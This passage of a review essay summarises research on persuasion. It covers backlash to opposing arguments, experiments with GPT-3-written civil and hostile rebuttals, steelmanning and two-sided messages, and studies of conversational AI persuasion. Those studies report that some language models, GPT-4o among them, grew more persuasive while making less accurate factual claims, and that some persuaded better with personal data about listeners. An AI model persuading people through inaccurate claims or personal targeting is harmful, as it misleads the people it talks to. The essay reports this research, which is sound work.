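The classic evidence is from Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). They chose 48 Stanford undergraduates, half for the death penalty and half against, and gave all of them two invented studies. One found that the death penalty deters murder, and the other found that it does not. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the first study 3.1 points better conducted than the second, while opponents rated the second 1.8 points better than the first. By the end, supporters said they had become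 an average of 1.5 points more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become 1.7 points less favourable.

Taber and Lodge found this unconvincing because the students had judged their own change of mind instead of giving their opinions before and after. They also suspected that later experiments had failed to find backlash because the arguments were too bland to annoy anyone. They therefore took arguments about gun control and affirmative action from political parties and interest groups such as the National Rifle Association and tested them on 262 students in two experiments.

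Taber and Lodge asked the students to be even-handed as they read four arguments on each side. Those who knew a lot about politics or felt strongly about the issue spent 25% to 50% longer on opposing arguments than on supportive ones. In the second experiment, the researchers asked students to write down their thoughts, and most of those about opposing arguments were criticisms. Views on affirmative action also became about 27% more extreme among the third of students who knew the most about politics.

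These groups had only about 40 students each, and the study had no control group. Everyone also read arguments on both sides, so the supportive ones could have hardened their opinions. Taber and Lodge did not compare contentious arguments with mild ones, so their results cannot show that the contentious tone mattered.

### Large studies rarely find backlash

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of opposing arguments from that of supportive ones, and *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) reports three. In the first, 2,122 Americans answered questions about gun control shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida. Some had seen invented research suggesting that gun laws do not work. Among people who had favoured stricter laws, support was 7 or 8 percentage points lower in this group than in the control group. In the second, supporters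 of a higher minimum wage who watched two videos arguing against an increase proposed a minimum wage about $1.70 lower than supporters who watched one video from each side.

The third experiment used the death-penalty materials from 1979. Guess and Coppock first repeated the original procedure with 118 people and got the same pattern, including self-reported movement in opposite directions. But everyone in that procedure reads the same mixture of evidence, so it can't show what effect the evidence had. When they instead compared people randomly given different mixtures, supporters and opponents both moved towards the evidence. The 1979 data contain a hint of this too, since both camps reported moving towards a study's result right after reading it, before they saw the details and criticisms.

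Across the three experiments, 23 of 24 average effects were in the direction of the evidence, although only 11 were statistically significant. Guess and Coppock say they cannot rule out backlash among a minority. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, a 1996 paper by Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao, had already concluded that mixed evidence polarizes some people, but not often.

Research on factual corrections followed a similar course. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had them. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2017), Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, and none backfired. An earlier version covering 36 issues had one exception, the claim about Iraq, according to the journalism site Poynter (2016). Beliefs moved significantly towards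 the correction on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives, according to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018).

These studies make it hard to believe that opposing information usually backfires. Someone who accepts the motivated-reasoning account could still reply that the researchers chose the issues, and that a person may not care much about the minimum wage. They could also reply that the messages were fairly polite and may never have provoked the feelings that are supposed to trigger motivated reasoning.

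### Arguing against people's most important opinions

Velez and Liu designed their experiments to address both replies. They asked participants to name a political issue they cared deeply about and state their position on it. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, turned each answer into a one-sentence statement for the participant to rate, then wrote arguments about it. The later experiments used an improved version of the model. Participants learned only at the end that a machine had written what they read.

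The method found strong opinions. In the first experiment, participants' average certainty was 97 out of 100. Abortion and health care came up often, but the answers across the first three experiments covered 66 topics, and no topic accounted for more than a quarter of the answers.

In Experiments 1 and 2, participants read four one-sentence arguments and wrote down their thoughts about each. The arguments were all supportive, all opposing, or two of each. For supporters of universal health care, one opposing argument was that waiting times for non-urgent treatment would probably be long. Opposing arguments did not change how strongly people agreed with their own statements, but they slightly lowered certainty in a few comparisons.

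Experiment 3 replaced the short arguments with paragraph-long "passionate rebuttals" written by GPT-3. These were forceful but civil. For example, one addressed to a supporter of universal health care agreed that health care should be a priority before objecting to the cost and the loss of choice. People who read a rebuttal agreed with their own statements 0.51 points less on a 7-point scale than people who read an unrelated text. That is 8.5% of the scale's range, a large effect for a single paragraph. The effect was even larger among people who knew a lot about politics, whom Taber and Lodge would have expected to resist most.

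In Experiment 4, Velez and Liu told the model to write an emotional reply that directly attacked what the participant had said. One participant who wanted free public college read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that people should stop expecting handouts. The reply is close to the angry essay on tuition in tone and some of its wording.

They also introduced two new measures. Attitude defence is a person's willingness to stand up for the opinion in situations such as a public interview or a campus speech. Attitude extremity, despite its name, is willingness to make sacrifices for the opinion, such as losing a friend or going to jail. The hostile paragraph raised attitude defence by 0.19 points and attitude extremity by 0.18 points on 7-point scales. Experiment 5 then randomly assigned people to a civil paragraph, a hostile one or an unrelated text.

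| Experiment | Opposing message | Comparison group read | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short neutral arguments, alone or mixed with supportive ones | Short supportive arguments | Strength unchanged; certainty 0.88 points lower out of 100 in one of four comparisons |
| 2 | Same as in Experiment 1 | Short supportive arguments | Strength unchanged; certainty up to 0.18 lower on a 9-point scale |
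| 3 | Civil paragraph | Unrelated text | Strength −0.51; certainty unchanged |
| 4 | Hostile paragraph | Unrelated text | Defence +0.19; extremity +0.18 |
| 5 | Civil paragraph | Unrelated text | Defence −0.22; extremity +0.09 (not significant) |
| 5 | Hostile paragraph | Unrelated text | Defence −0.02 (not significant); extremity +0.20 |

### Problems with the comparison

Only Experiment 5 tested civil and hostile paragraphs side by side, and neither of its measures showed both civil arguments softening opinions and hostile ones hardening them. The civil paragraph made people less willing to defend their opinions but not less willing to make sacrifices for them. The hostile paragraph made people more willing to make sacrifices, as in Experiment 4, but this time it did not make them more willing to defend their opinions.

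Velez and Liu report how each paragraph compared with the unrelated text, but not how the two paragraphs compared with each other. The gap between the two paragraphs was 0.20 points on defence and 0.11 on extremity. If the three groups were similar in size and in how much their answers varied, the standard errors of these gaps (how much they would vary by chance) were roughly 0.09 and 0.07. The gap on defence is a little over twice its standard error and so is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap on extremity is only about 1.6 times its standard error and could be due to chance. On this rough calculation, Experiment 5 supports the claim that hostility cancels an argument's softening effect better than it supports the claim that hostile arguments harden opinions more than civil ones do.

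The change of measures also makes the experiments harder to compare. Velez and Liu had a good reason for it. In most of the experiments, more than 80% of participants gave the highest possible rating for strength before reading anything, so the scale could record softening but almost no hardening. The first three experiments could therefore have missed some backlash, and the contrast between Experiments 3 and 4 reflects a change in measure as well as tone. Experiment 3 also recruited its participants through a different company from the others.

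The new measures do not track a person's position, either. A woman who becomes more willing to lose a friend over free tuition may still score 95 on the tuition scale. She has become more committed, which matters in politics, but this is backlash in a looser sense than usual because she has not moved away from the essay's position.

Velez and Liu set out to vary the tone of the model's arguments, but the distance between those arguments and participants' views may have changed too, because the model was told to disagree without being told what to propose instead. One participant wanted to move money from defence to fighting pollution. The civil reply acknowledged that pollution was a pressing problem and ended with a call to balance the two. The hostile reply called the participant's agenda "misguided" and offered no compromise. A reader might have preferred the civil reply because it was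 polite, took the participant's concern seriously, or took a position closer to the participant's.

The difference in tone was also smaller than the labels suggest. A supposedly neutral reply in Experiment 5 called one participant's claim about the US Department of Justice "baseless" and "dangerous". OpenAI's content filters kept derogatory terms out of the hostile replies, so they were milder than much of what people read on social media. Real abuse might have a larger effect, or people might be so used to it that they ignore it.

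### Why hostility might have this effect

In the motivated-reasoning account, opinions harden because people argue back. Velez and Liu could check this in Experiment 1, where participants wrote down their thoughts. About 9% of responses to supportive arguments rejected or belittled them, compared with 25% of responses to opposing ones. People did argue back, but their opinions did not harden, even when Velez and Liu told them to focus on what the arguments meant to them, given their beliefs, and not to worry about accuracy. Arguing back is therefore not enough to harden opinions, at least when the arguments are short and neutral. Participants in the experiments with hostile paragraphs did not write down their thoughts, so those experiments cannot show whether people argued back harder against hostile arguments.

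Counterarguing may matter more when the argument is poor. In *Testing a Dual Path Framework of the Boomerang Effect*, Zhao (2017) gave 458 people messages with arguments of varying quality about the legal age for drinking or marriage. Among people who disagreed with the message, weak arguments produced backlash, and counterarguing explained this better than anger did. Hostile messages might then backfire partly because they replace reasons with insults, which readers can easily dismiss. Ruling out this explanation in the Velez and Liu experiments would require independent readers to rate the reasons in the civil and hostile paragraphs as equally good.

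Velez and Liu suggest that people respond in the tone in which they are addressed. On this account, a reader treated with contempt returns it, and the exchange becomes a fight in which conceding a point means losing. Respectful treatment gives the reader less to defend. Velez and Liu connect this idea with field experiments by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, in which canvassers changed attitudes by exchanging stories with people without judging them. The idea is plausible, but Velez and Liu did not test it in their study, where participants read a single paragraph and had nobody to answer.

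Some evidence points the other way. *I understand your perspective* (2026), a study of AI-written arguments, cites earlier social media research that found a reply was more likely to persuade when it matched the social style of the original post, including when both were confrontational. People who post aggressively may see a gentle reply as weak, or may enjoy a fight. However, commenters choose their own tone, and those who reply sharply may differ in other ways that affect persuasion, such as how well they know the subject.

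Researchers could test the role of reciprocated hostility by letting participants reply. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, a 2026 study of conversations with ChatGPT, used a language model to compare transcripts two at a time and judge in which one the participant was more dismissive or argumentative. If participants were randomly assigned to a polite or a rude chatbot, the same method would show whether people return the rudeness and whether those who do are the ones whose opinions harden.

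Hostility may also threaten a person's identity. Calling free tuition a demand for handouts implies that its supporters are lazy, so a supporter who concedes the point seems to concede the insult. People may also hold a position because it marks them as members of a group. Velez and Liu did not measure whether readers felt threatened in these ways, but they cite an experiment in which Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand told people that the leader of their own party, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed with a persuasive message. The message persuaded people about as well as it did without that information. Conflict with group loyalty therefore does not always block persuasion, though it may matter more when the message insults the group.

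Tone could also affect psychological discrepancy, since an insulting essay may make the author's position feel further from the reader's own than it is. These explanations are compatible, and only counterarguing has been tested directly.

### Civility in AI arguments

Language models tend to write politely unless told not to. *I understand your perspective* found that AI-written counterarguments consistently expressed trust in the person they addressed. Paid raters compared them with human comments that had changed someone's mind, and in 83% of cases judged the AI's version more likely to do so. The raters were judging how persuasive the comments seemed, and they were not the people the comments were meant to persuade.

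Studies of opinion change also suggest that talking with an AI system need not provoke backlash. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people held spoken conversations with a language model that either took no set side or argued that something had gone "too far" or "not far enough". All three versions shifted opinions. Two of them had a larger effect on people who had disagreed with the model at the start, although those people also had more room to move towards it.

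Politeness does not help much if the listener distrusts the speaker. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), ChatGPT changed people's opinions less when they had first read that it might be politically biased.

Simulations without human participants may mislead researchers who study tone. *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026) reports debates between AI agents in which the researchers made some agents toxic. The toxic agents won between 60% and 75% of the time, depending on the model and the side they argued. If people reacted as these agents did, Velez and Liu's hostile paragraphs should have been more persuasive, but they were not.

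## What stating the other side's case does for a persuader

Some of the civil paragraphs in Velez and Liu's experiments acknowledged the reader's concerns before objecting, so fairness as well as tone may have softened opinions. Some philosophers advise persuaders to state the other side's case in full before answering it, and experiments support part of this advice. Persuaders who raise objections and answer them are slightly more persuasive, on average, than those who ignore objections. Describing the other side accurately without answering it adds little or no persuasive effect, though it avoids the loss of trust that comes from distorting it.

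### The advice and the reasons for it

In 2013 the philosopher Daniel Dennett advised critics to begin by restating their opponent's position so clearly, vividly and fairly that the opponent would find no fault with the restatement. He credited the idea to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, who had recommended something similar in 1960. Dennett's remaining rules are to list points of agreement, mention anything the critic has learned from the opponent, and only then start criticising. People often call this approach steelmanning, but Younis (2026) points out in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* that Dennett asks for a faithful restatement, not an improved one.

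Rapoport and Dennett both thought the practice would help a critic persuade. Suppose a man who favours means-tested fees tells the supporter of free tuition that she sees university as something a decent society provides for everyone, like a public library, and that she fears fees would turn students into customers. If he has got her view right, she can't dismiss his next point by saying he has misunderstood her. She may also think him honest, since he has just stated a case that doesn't help his own. And she has less reason to be defensive, because he is arguing with what she actually believes.

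Repeating her best argument is also risky. If other people are listening, some may never have thought of it, and they may like it better than his reply.

### Objections raised and objections answered

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that compare one-sided messages, which give only the reasons for the persuader's position, with two-sided messages, which also mention opposing arguments. A two-sided message is refutational if it answers those arguments and nonrefutational if it only acknowledges them. The calm essay on tuition is nonrefutational on one point, because its author grants that free tuition is simple to run and moves on. The author could make it refutational by adding that means-tested fees would be simple too, since the tax office already has records of what families earn.

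In 1999 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, of 107 studies comparing one-sided and two-sided messages, with 20,111 participants. He described the results again in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002). Across 42 studies, two-sided messages that answered the opposing arguments were more persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average correlation of 0.08. Across the other 65, two-sided messages that mentioned opposing arguments without answering them were less persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average correlation of −0.05. A correlation of zero means the two kinds of message persuaded equally well. Mike Allen's 1991 meta-analysis had also found that persuaders benefit from raising objections when they answer them.

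These differences are small. A correlation of 0.08 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.16, and one of −0.05 to a *d* of about −0.10. If opinions on tuition had a standard deviation of 30 points, an author would gain about 5 points by answering objections and lose about 3 by only mentioning them, compared with leaving them out. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, warn that averages like these may be too high, because studies with small effects are less likely to be published.

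O'Keefe and Hoeken also pooled all 107 studies without separating the two kinds of two-sided message, and the average correlation was −0.002. The average is near zero because the gain from answering objections and the loss from merely mentioning them almost exactly cancel out (42 studies at 0.08 and 65 at −0.05 average to about 0.001). Someone who saw only the pooled figure would wrongly conclude that it makes no difference whether a persuader mentions the other side.

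The results also varied widely from study to study. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new study of the same kind would probably fall, and it ran from −0.277 to 0.273. Part of that spread comes from mixing refutational and nonrefutational messages, but probably not all of it. O'Keefe and Hoeken examined 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to use humour or tell a story, and then narrowed the comparisons to particular kinds of message or audience. Of the 52 averages that were statistically significant after one such restriction, 49 had prediction intervals that included both gains and losses in persuasiveness. Answering objections is therefore a sensible choice for a persuader, but it could make a particular message less persuasive.

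O'Keefe's explanation for the loss is that a persuader who mentions an objection without answering it gives the audience a reason to disagree. Readers who had already thought of the objection may also conclude that the persuader has no answer to it. A good answer removes the objection and shows that the persuader was not hiding it. O'Keefe found that refutational messages made the source more credible as well as more persuasive. A good answer may also help people resist the objection when they hear it from someone else, an effect psychologists call inoculation.

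How much harm an unanswered objection does outside advertising is less clear. Younis says O'Keefe's meta-analysis found no difference in persuasiveness, outside advertising, between one-sided messages and messages that mention an objection without answering it. O'Keefe's own summary, which doesn't separate out advertising, describes a small but dependable loss. Either way, a persuader gains nothing on average by mentioning an objection and leaving it unanswered.

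Advertising is an exception to the rule about answering objections. According to PsyBlog's *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive*, O'Keefe's data showed that advertisements were about equally persuasive whether or not they answered the criticisms they mentioned. PsyBlog suggests that people ignore an advertisement's attempt at balance because they know it is an advertisement. But Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of advertising research found that two-sided advertisements made the source more credible and improved attitudes to the brand, which seems unlikely if people ignore the balance.

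A better explanation may be that people expect sellers to hide flaws, so an admission earns enough trust to make up for the flaw. The mobster who argued for stronger law enforcement gained credibility in a similar way. Advertisers can also choose which flaw to admit. A company can admit that its boots come in only two colours without answering the objection, but a politician can hardly leave it unanswered that a plan would bankrupt the universities. Ayn Crowley and Wayne Hoyer argued in 1994 that refutation matters most when the objection concerns something the audience considers important.

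The audience's starting position seems to matter less than psychologists once thought. In the 1940s Hovland and his colleagues tested messages about the American war against Japan. The one-sided version worked better on people who already agreed, and the two-sided version on people who did not. O'Keefe found no such pattern across the later studies. Sympathetic audiences and less educated audiences also responded better when the persuader raised objections and answered them.

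### Persuaders who distort the other side

An unfair account of the other side might still do harm, even if a fair one helps only when an answer follows. Younis tested this in three experiments whose predictions were registered before the data came in. Each experiment had 200 participants, who read six short exchanges about which of two charities deserved a donation. In one, the choice was between a charity with low overheads and one with high overheads that achieved more for the money.

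Speaker A gave two arguments for one charity. Speaker B argued for the other charity after restating A's arguments accurately, misrepresenting them or not mentioning them. B's own argument was identical in all three versions, and the accurate and inaccurate restatements had the same number of words. One group of 200 rated how trustworthy B was, another rated how reasonable B's response was, and the third rated B's persuasiveness and said which charity they would choose. The table gives the differences in points on 7-point scales. A positive number means the version named first scored higher.

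| Outcome | Accurate restatement vs misrepresentation | No restatement vs misrepresentation | Accurate restatement vs none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 0.39 (*d* = 0.34) | 0.35 (*d* = 0.30) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Reasonableness | 0.74 (*d* = 0.55) | 0.67 (*d* = 0.49) | 0.07 (not significant) |
| Attitude | 0.15 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) | 0.17 (not significant) |
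| Choice of charity | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.11 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |

Speakers who misrepresented their opponent seemed less trustworthy and much less reasonable, but they were about as persuasive as the others. Younis suggests that participants judged the speaker's conduct separately from the speaker's argument. That would be sensible, since someone who is unfair to an opponent can still be right about which charity does more good.

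Accurate restatement did no better than silence on any measure, but this was a weak test of Dennett's advice. Speaker B never answered A's arguments, so the exchanges were nonrefutational, and O'Keefe's results already gave little reason to expect a benefit. The restatements were also some way short of Dennett's standard. In a preliminary test, 81 people rated their accuracy at an average of 4.88 out of 7, where 4 meant "undecided". (The misrepresentations averaged 2.54.)

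The participants were also bystanders. Rapoport and Dennett were mainly concerned with the opponent, who may relax when she sees that the critic has understood her. A bystander has no position for B to misunderstand, so he has no reason to feel relieved when B describes the other side accurately.

The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Accurate restatement raised the attitude score by 0.17 points compared with no restatement, with a standard error of 0.11, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.39. The standardised estimate (*d* = 0.13) is close to the 0.16 that O'Keefe's data imply for refutational messages. The attitude score combined agreement with the speaker with answers about how persuasive the message was, so it measured perceived persuasiveness as much as opinion. Participants also gave no rating before they read the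 exchange.

Some earlier experiments found that straw men affect persuasion, though not always in the same direction. In 2009 George Bizer and two colleagues asked people to choose between two fictitious political candidates, one of whom used a straw man in some versions. The straw man made no difference overall. It helped the candidate when participants believed the election was in a distant state, but not when they believed it was in their own. It was also more persuasive to people who like to reach a firm opinion quickly. Bizer and his colleagues concluded that straw men work best on people who are not reading carefully.

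By contrast, Jennifer Schumann and her colleagues found that people agreed less with speakers who used straw men than with speakers who made comparable arguments fairly. In one experiment, French readers found a straw man less acceptable when it began with *puisque* ("since"), perhaps because the word drew their attention to what the speaker was attributing to the opponent.

Charity is also a less contentious subject than politics, where readers may forgive a distortion that favours their own side. In *Fallacies and biases*, Seremeta, Flecken and Andone (2024) predicted that people would accept a political straw man that suited their ideology and detect one that did not. They concluded that how people rate a political argument is separate from whether they can identify the fallacy in it. A partisan might therefore recognise a straw man and still approve of the argument.

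A speaker who loses trust may be less persuasive later, since credible sources persuade more. But Younis measured reactions to single exchanges between strangers, so the experiments cannot show whether a reputation for distortion has this effect.

### Openness without a change of mind

Acknowledging the other side may have a different benefit for people with strong opinions. It can make them more willing to reconsider, even if they do not change their minds. Psychologists call this openness and usually measure it by asking people how willing they are to think about the opposing view. The supporter of free tuition could become more open after reading an essay and still put herself at 95.

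*Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for Morally Based Attitudes* (Xu and Petty, 2021) examines opinions that people regard as matters of right and wrong. *When people hold morally-based attitudes* (Young, 2021) describes the experiments. The first two, with 375 Americans, covered gun control and whether Nazis should be allowed to speak in high schools. Participants who opposed letting Nazis speak read strong arguments for allowing it. In the two-sided version, the message's writer added that some people might find this "too much" for high school students.

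Among people who read the one-sided version, those with a stronger moral basis for their opinion were less open to the opposing view. This relationship disappeared among people who read the two-sided version. The added remark was brief and did not refute anything, so although persuasion seems to depend on the persuader answering objections, openness may not.

The acknowledgement had to be respectful. In a follow-up experiment, the author credited the other side only with feeble reasons, such as that guns are bad because they make upsetting loud noises, and this message worked no better than a one-sided one. It resembles what Aikin and Casey call a weak man, and it may have failed because readers noticed that the author had avoided readers' real reasons. Xu and Petty's explanation is that people appreciate it when someone acknowledges their side.

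*Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes* (Xu and Petty, 2024) extended the finding to topics less tied to morality, in three studies with 963 people. The two-sided message again had a greater advantage among people with stronger opinions, including those who were more certain of them.

Openness might be a first step towards changing one's mind, as Xu and Petty believe, but their two-sided messages did not change attitudes more than one-sided ones did. Some of their questions measured how favourably people viewed the message in general, rather than their willingness to reconsider. The best sign of a practical effect comes from an experiment with people who did not support requiring everyone to always wear masks outdoors during the Covid-19 pandemic. The two-sided message increased both their openness and their stated intention to wear masks more often,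 but the researchers did not check whether they did so.

### When the other side has evidence

Persuaders sometimes have to acknowledge opposing evidence as well as opposing arguments. The scientific consensus is that homeopathy is no more effective than a placebo, but individual studies that appear to support it are easy to find. In *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages*, Liekefett and Becker (2026) tested the effect of mentioning those studies in three experiments with 1,124 people who believed in homeopathy. Some participants read about the favourable studies before the consensus, and others read the same texts in the opposite order.

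In the first two experiments, participants also rated the trustworthiness of research on homeopathy after each text. Those who read the favourable studies first were more likely to say at the end that homeopathy does not work, by 16 percentage points in the first experiment and 15 in the second. Liekefett and Becker attribute this to people's desire to be consistent. Someone who has just read encouraging studies and called the research trustworthy can't easily dismiss it when it turns out to contradict her, whereas someone who reads the consensus first can call it untrustworthy straight away.

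The third experiment supported this explanation. The favourable-studies-first order again did better, by 18 points, when people gave a rating between the two texts, but the order made no significant difference when they didn't. The earlier results should therefore not be attributed entirely to two-sided messages, since the change depended on getting people to commit themselves halfway through.

In the third experiment, a one-sided message that gave only the consensus changed the most minds. Three of the four two-sided versions did significantly worse. The exception put the favourable studies first and asked for the rating before giving the consensus. None of the four explained what was wrong with the favourable studies or why a few of them don't undermine the consensus, so the result fits O'Keefe's finding that unanswered objections don't help. The objections were also unusually strong, because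 they gave believers scientific support for what they already thought.

Liekefett and Becker still recommend mentioning the favourable studies, partly because it is more honest. They also point out that in a real conversation, a believer will probably bring up the studies herself if the persuader doesn't. The consensus would then come first and the favourable studies second, which was the least effective order in the third experiment when participants rated the research between the two.

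The experiments support stating and answering the other side's case more than they support steelmanning it, because nobody in them improved an opponent's argument before replying, and an improved argument needs a better reply. Xu and Petty's results suggest choosing an objection that the other side takes seriously, and O'Keefe's suggest then answering it. An advocate without a good answer would probably persuade more people by leaving the objection out, at least until someone else raises it.

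## How strong reasons and dense information persuade

A persuader who raises an objection needs a good answer to it, and a good answer helps more when the audience is listening closely. In psychology experiments, strong reasons mainly move people who are motivated to think about them, while others rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise. In recent experiments with AI systems, conversations that contained more factual claims usually shifted opinion further. This suggests that an informative style persuades, but none of these experiments compared moderate positions with extreme ones.

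### Thinking about reasons or relying on cues

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed the elaboration likelihood model to explain why the same feature of a message can matter a great deal in one experiment and not at all in another. Elaboration means thinking about a message by checking it against what one knows, questioning it and coming up with objections. People do more of this when the subject affects them and they have the time and knowledge to follow the argument. They then take what the model calls the central route, and change their opinions if the arguments leave them with mostly favourable thoughts. People with little motivation or ability to think about the message take the peripheral route, relying on cues such as an expert's name or the message's length.

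Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested the model in 1981. Students at the University of Missouri heard a recording that proposed a compulsory final exam in each student's major. Some heard that the exam would start the following year, so they would have to take it, and others that it would start in ten years. The recording gave either strong arguments, with statistics on how such exams had worked elsewhere, or weak ones, such as that a friend of the author's had taken one and now had a prestigious job. The proposal supposedly came from either a national commission on higher education or a class at a local high school.

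Students who expected to take the exam responded mainly to the strength of the arguments, while those who did not expect to take it responded mainly to the source. A mother whose daughter starts university next year would therefore judge the calm essay on tuition by its reasons, while a neighbour without children might consider only who wrote it.

A moderate style could help by either route. The neighbour might take a calm tone as a sign that the author is sensible. The mother might feel less need to defend herself and so consider the reasons more fairly. In the model, the same feature can work in different ways depending on how much people think. This makes the model flexible but, like social judgment theory, hard to refute. Its most testable prediction is that the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments widens as people think more.

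### What makes a reason strong

Petty and Cacioppo identified strong arguments by asking students to write down their thoughts about a large number of arguments. They classed an argument as strong if it produced mostly favourable thoughts. This makes the claim that strong arguments persuade people who think about them nearly circular, because "strong" roughly means that people like the argument when they think about it. The 1981 experiment still tested whether the effect of strength depended on the exam affecting the students, and it might not have. But the definition doesn't help an advocate write a strong argument.

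Daniel O'Keefe, whose meta-analysis compared one-sided and two-sided messages, proposed a way to avoid this circularity. He argued that the strong and weak arguments in these experiments differed mainly in how desirable their claimed consequences were. One strong argument for the exam was that graduates of universities with such exams earned higher starting salaries. A weak one was that the exam would continue a tradition going back to the ancient Greeks. A student could believe both claims but care only about the salary.

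If O'Keefe is right, a strong reason in this research need not be well reasoned. The salary argument could rest on a flawed comparison between rich and poor universities and still count as strong if students liked the promised salaries.

Consequences also have to seem likely. A common way to express this is

force of an argument = how likely the consequence seems × how desirable it is

Suppose the supporter of free tuition reads that means-tested fees would pay the rent of 5,000 poorer students. She rates this outcome 6 out of 10 for desirability and gives it an even chance of happening, so the argument scores 3 (6 × 0.5). Another author promises that the fees would end student poverty. She rates that 10 but gives it a one in ten chance, so the argument scores 1 (10 × 0.1). With these invented numbers, the modest promise scores higher because she thinks it more likely to come true. If she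 had thought both equally likely, the extravagant promise would have scored higher.

An extreme consequence is different from an extreme position. One advocate might ask for only a small registration fee but warn that universities will collapse within five years without it. Another might propose closing every public university because taxpayers would save a little money. On O'Keefe's account, the first advocate should be more persuasive, provided that people believe the warning. The account also suggests that arguments that are moderate in every respect have a weakness, because a slight benefit from a slight change gives readers little reason to care.

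### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Experiments with AI can test the content of arguments on hundreds of issues instead of one exam. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), 19 language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues in about 91,000 conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average. The table shows how many percentage points each of several changes added to a model's persuasive effect.

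| Change | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 6.1 to 6.9 | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence instead of a bare instruction to persuade | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model added to open-source models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
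| Information about the listener | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The reward model was a second AI system that predicted which of at least 12 draft replies would change the listener's opinion most, and the chatbot sent that reply. This is a form of post-training, meaning training that adapts a model after its initial training on large amounts of text. Companies' own post-training also affected persuasiveness. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

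Models were most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence, one of eight strategies that the researchers assigned at random. Storytelling was less persuasive. Simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could worked better than moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and shared experiences.

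Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the pattern to information density, the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but with only eight strategies, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.99. More convincing evidence comes from a broader analysis of all the experimental conditions, in which information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

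Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. An automated fact-checker rated 81% of all claims as accurate. The newer version of GPT-4o was among the most persuasive models. When instructed to use facts, it made more claims, but 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

### Tailoring and interaction

Other experiments mostly agree that information about the listener makes messages only slightly more persuasive, even though political campaigns spend heavily on tailoring messages to individuals. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that messages GPT-4 tailored using data about each reader were not significantly more persuasive than generic ones. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) is an exception. In its short online debates, GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive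 than human opponents only when it had personal information about the other person.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) tested tailoring and interaction together. In two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, GPT-4 argued against participants' views, on immigration in one and on the role of teachers' political opinions in schools in the other. Participants read a generic message, read a tailored message, or had a six-turn conversation in which the model either argued directly or followed the style of a motivational interview. In a motivational interview, the questioner draws out a person's own doubts and offers no new arguments.

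The treatments generally shifted opinions by 2.5 to 4 points, and neither tailoring nor interaction clearly increased the effect. The motivational interview was often the least effective treatment, and it had no significant effect on immigration views. This fits the idea that people need to hear reasons to change their minds.

Argyle and colleagues expected the conversations to be more persuasive, based on the elaboration likelihood model, since people who have to reply should think harder about the arguments. But their result is only a partial test of the model because they never gave anyone weak arguments. According to the model, thinking harder makes strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so, so with arguments of middling quality it could make no difference.

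Their result is harder to reconcile with the gain of about 3 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found for conversation, because the American experiments had enough participants to detect a difference of that size. One possible explanation is the amount of information. The main arguments in the American experiments were much the same in every treatment, whereas the British conversations may have let the models make many more claims than would fit in a 200-word message.

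### Removing facts and asking for more

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested the role of facts more directly. Chatbots argued for candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). The chatbots still moved people towards candidates they had opposed, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. When the researchers told the models not to use facts and evidence, the effect fell by more than half.

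Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, think this comparison may exaggerate the role of facts, because a model that must avoid facts may argue worse in other ways too. They asked models for more facts instead. In two experiments with 19,145 people in total, seven models argued about raising the American minimum wage to $15 an hour and about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents.

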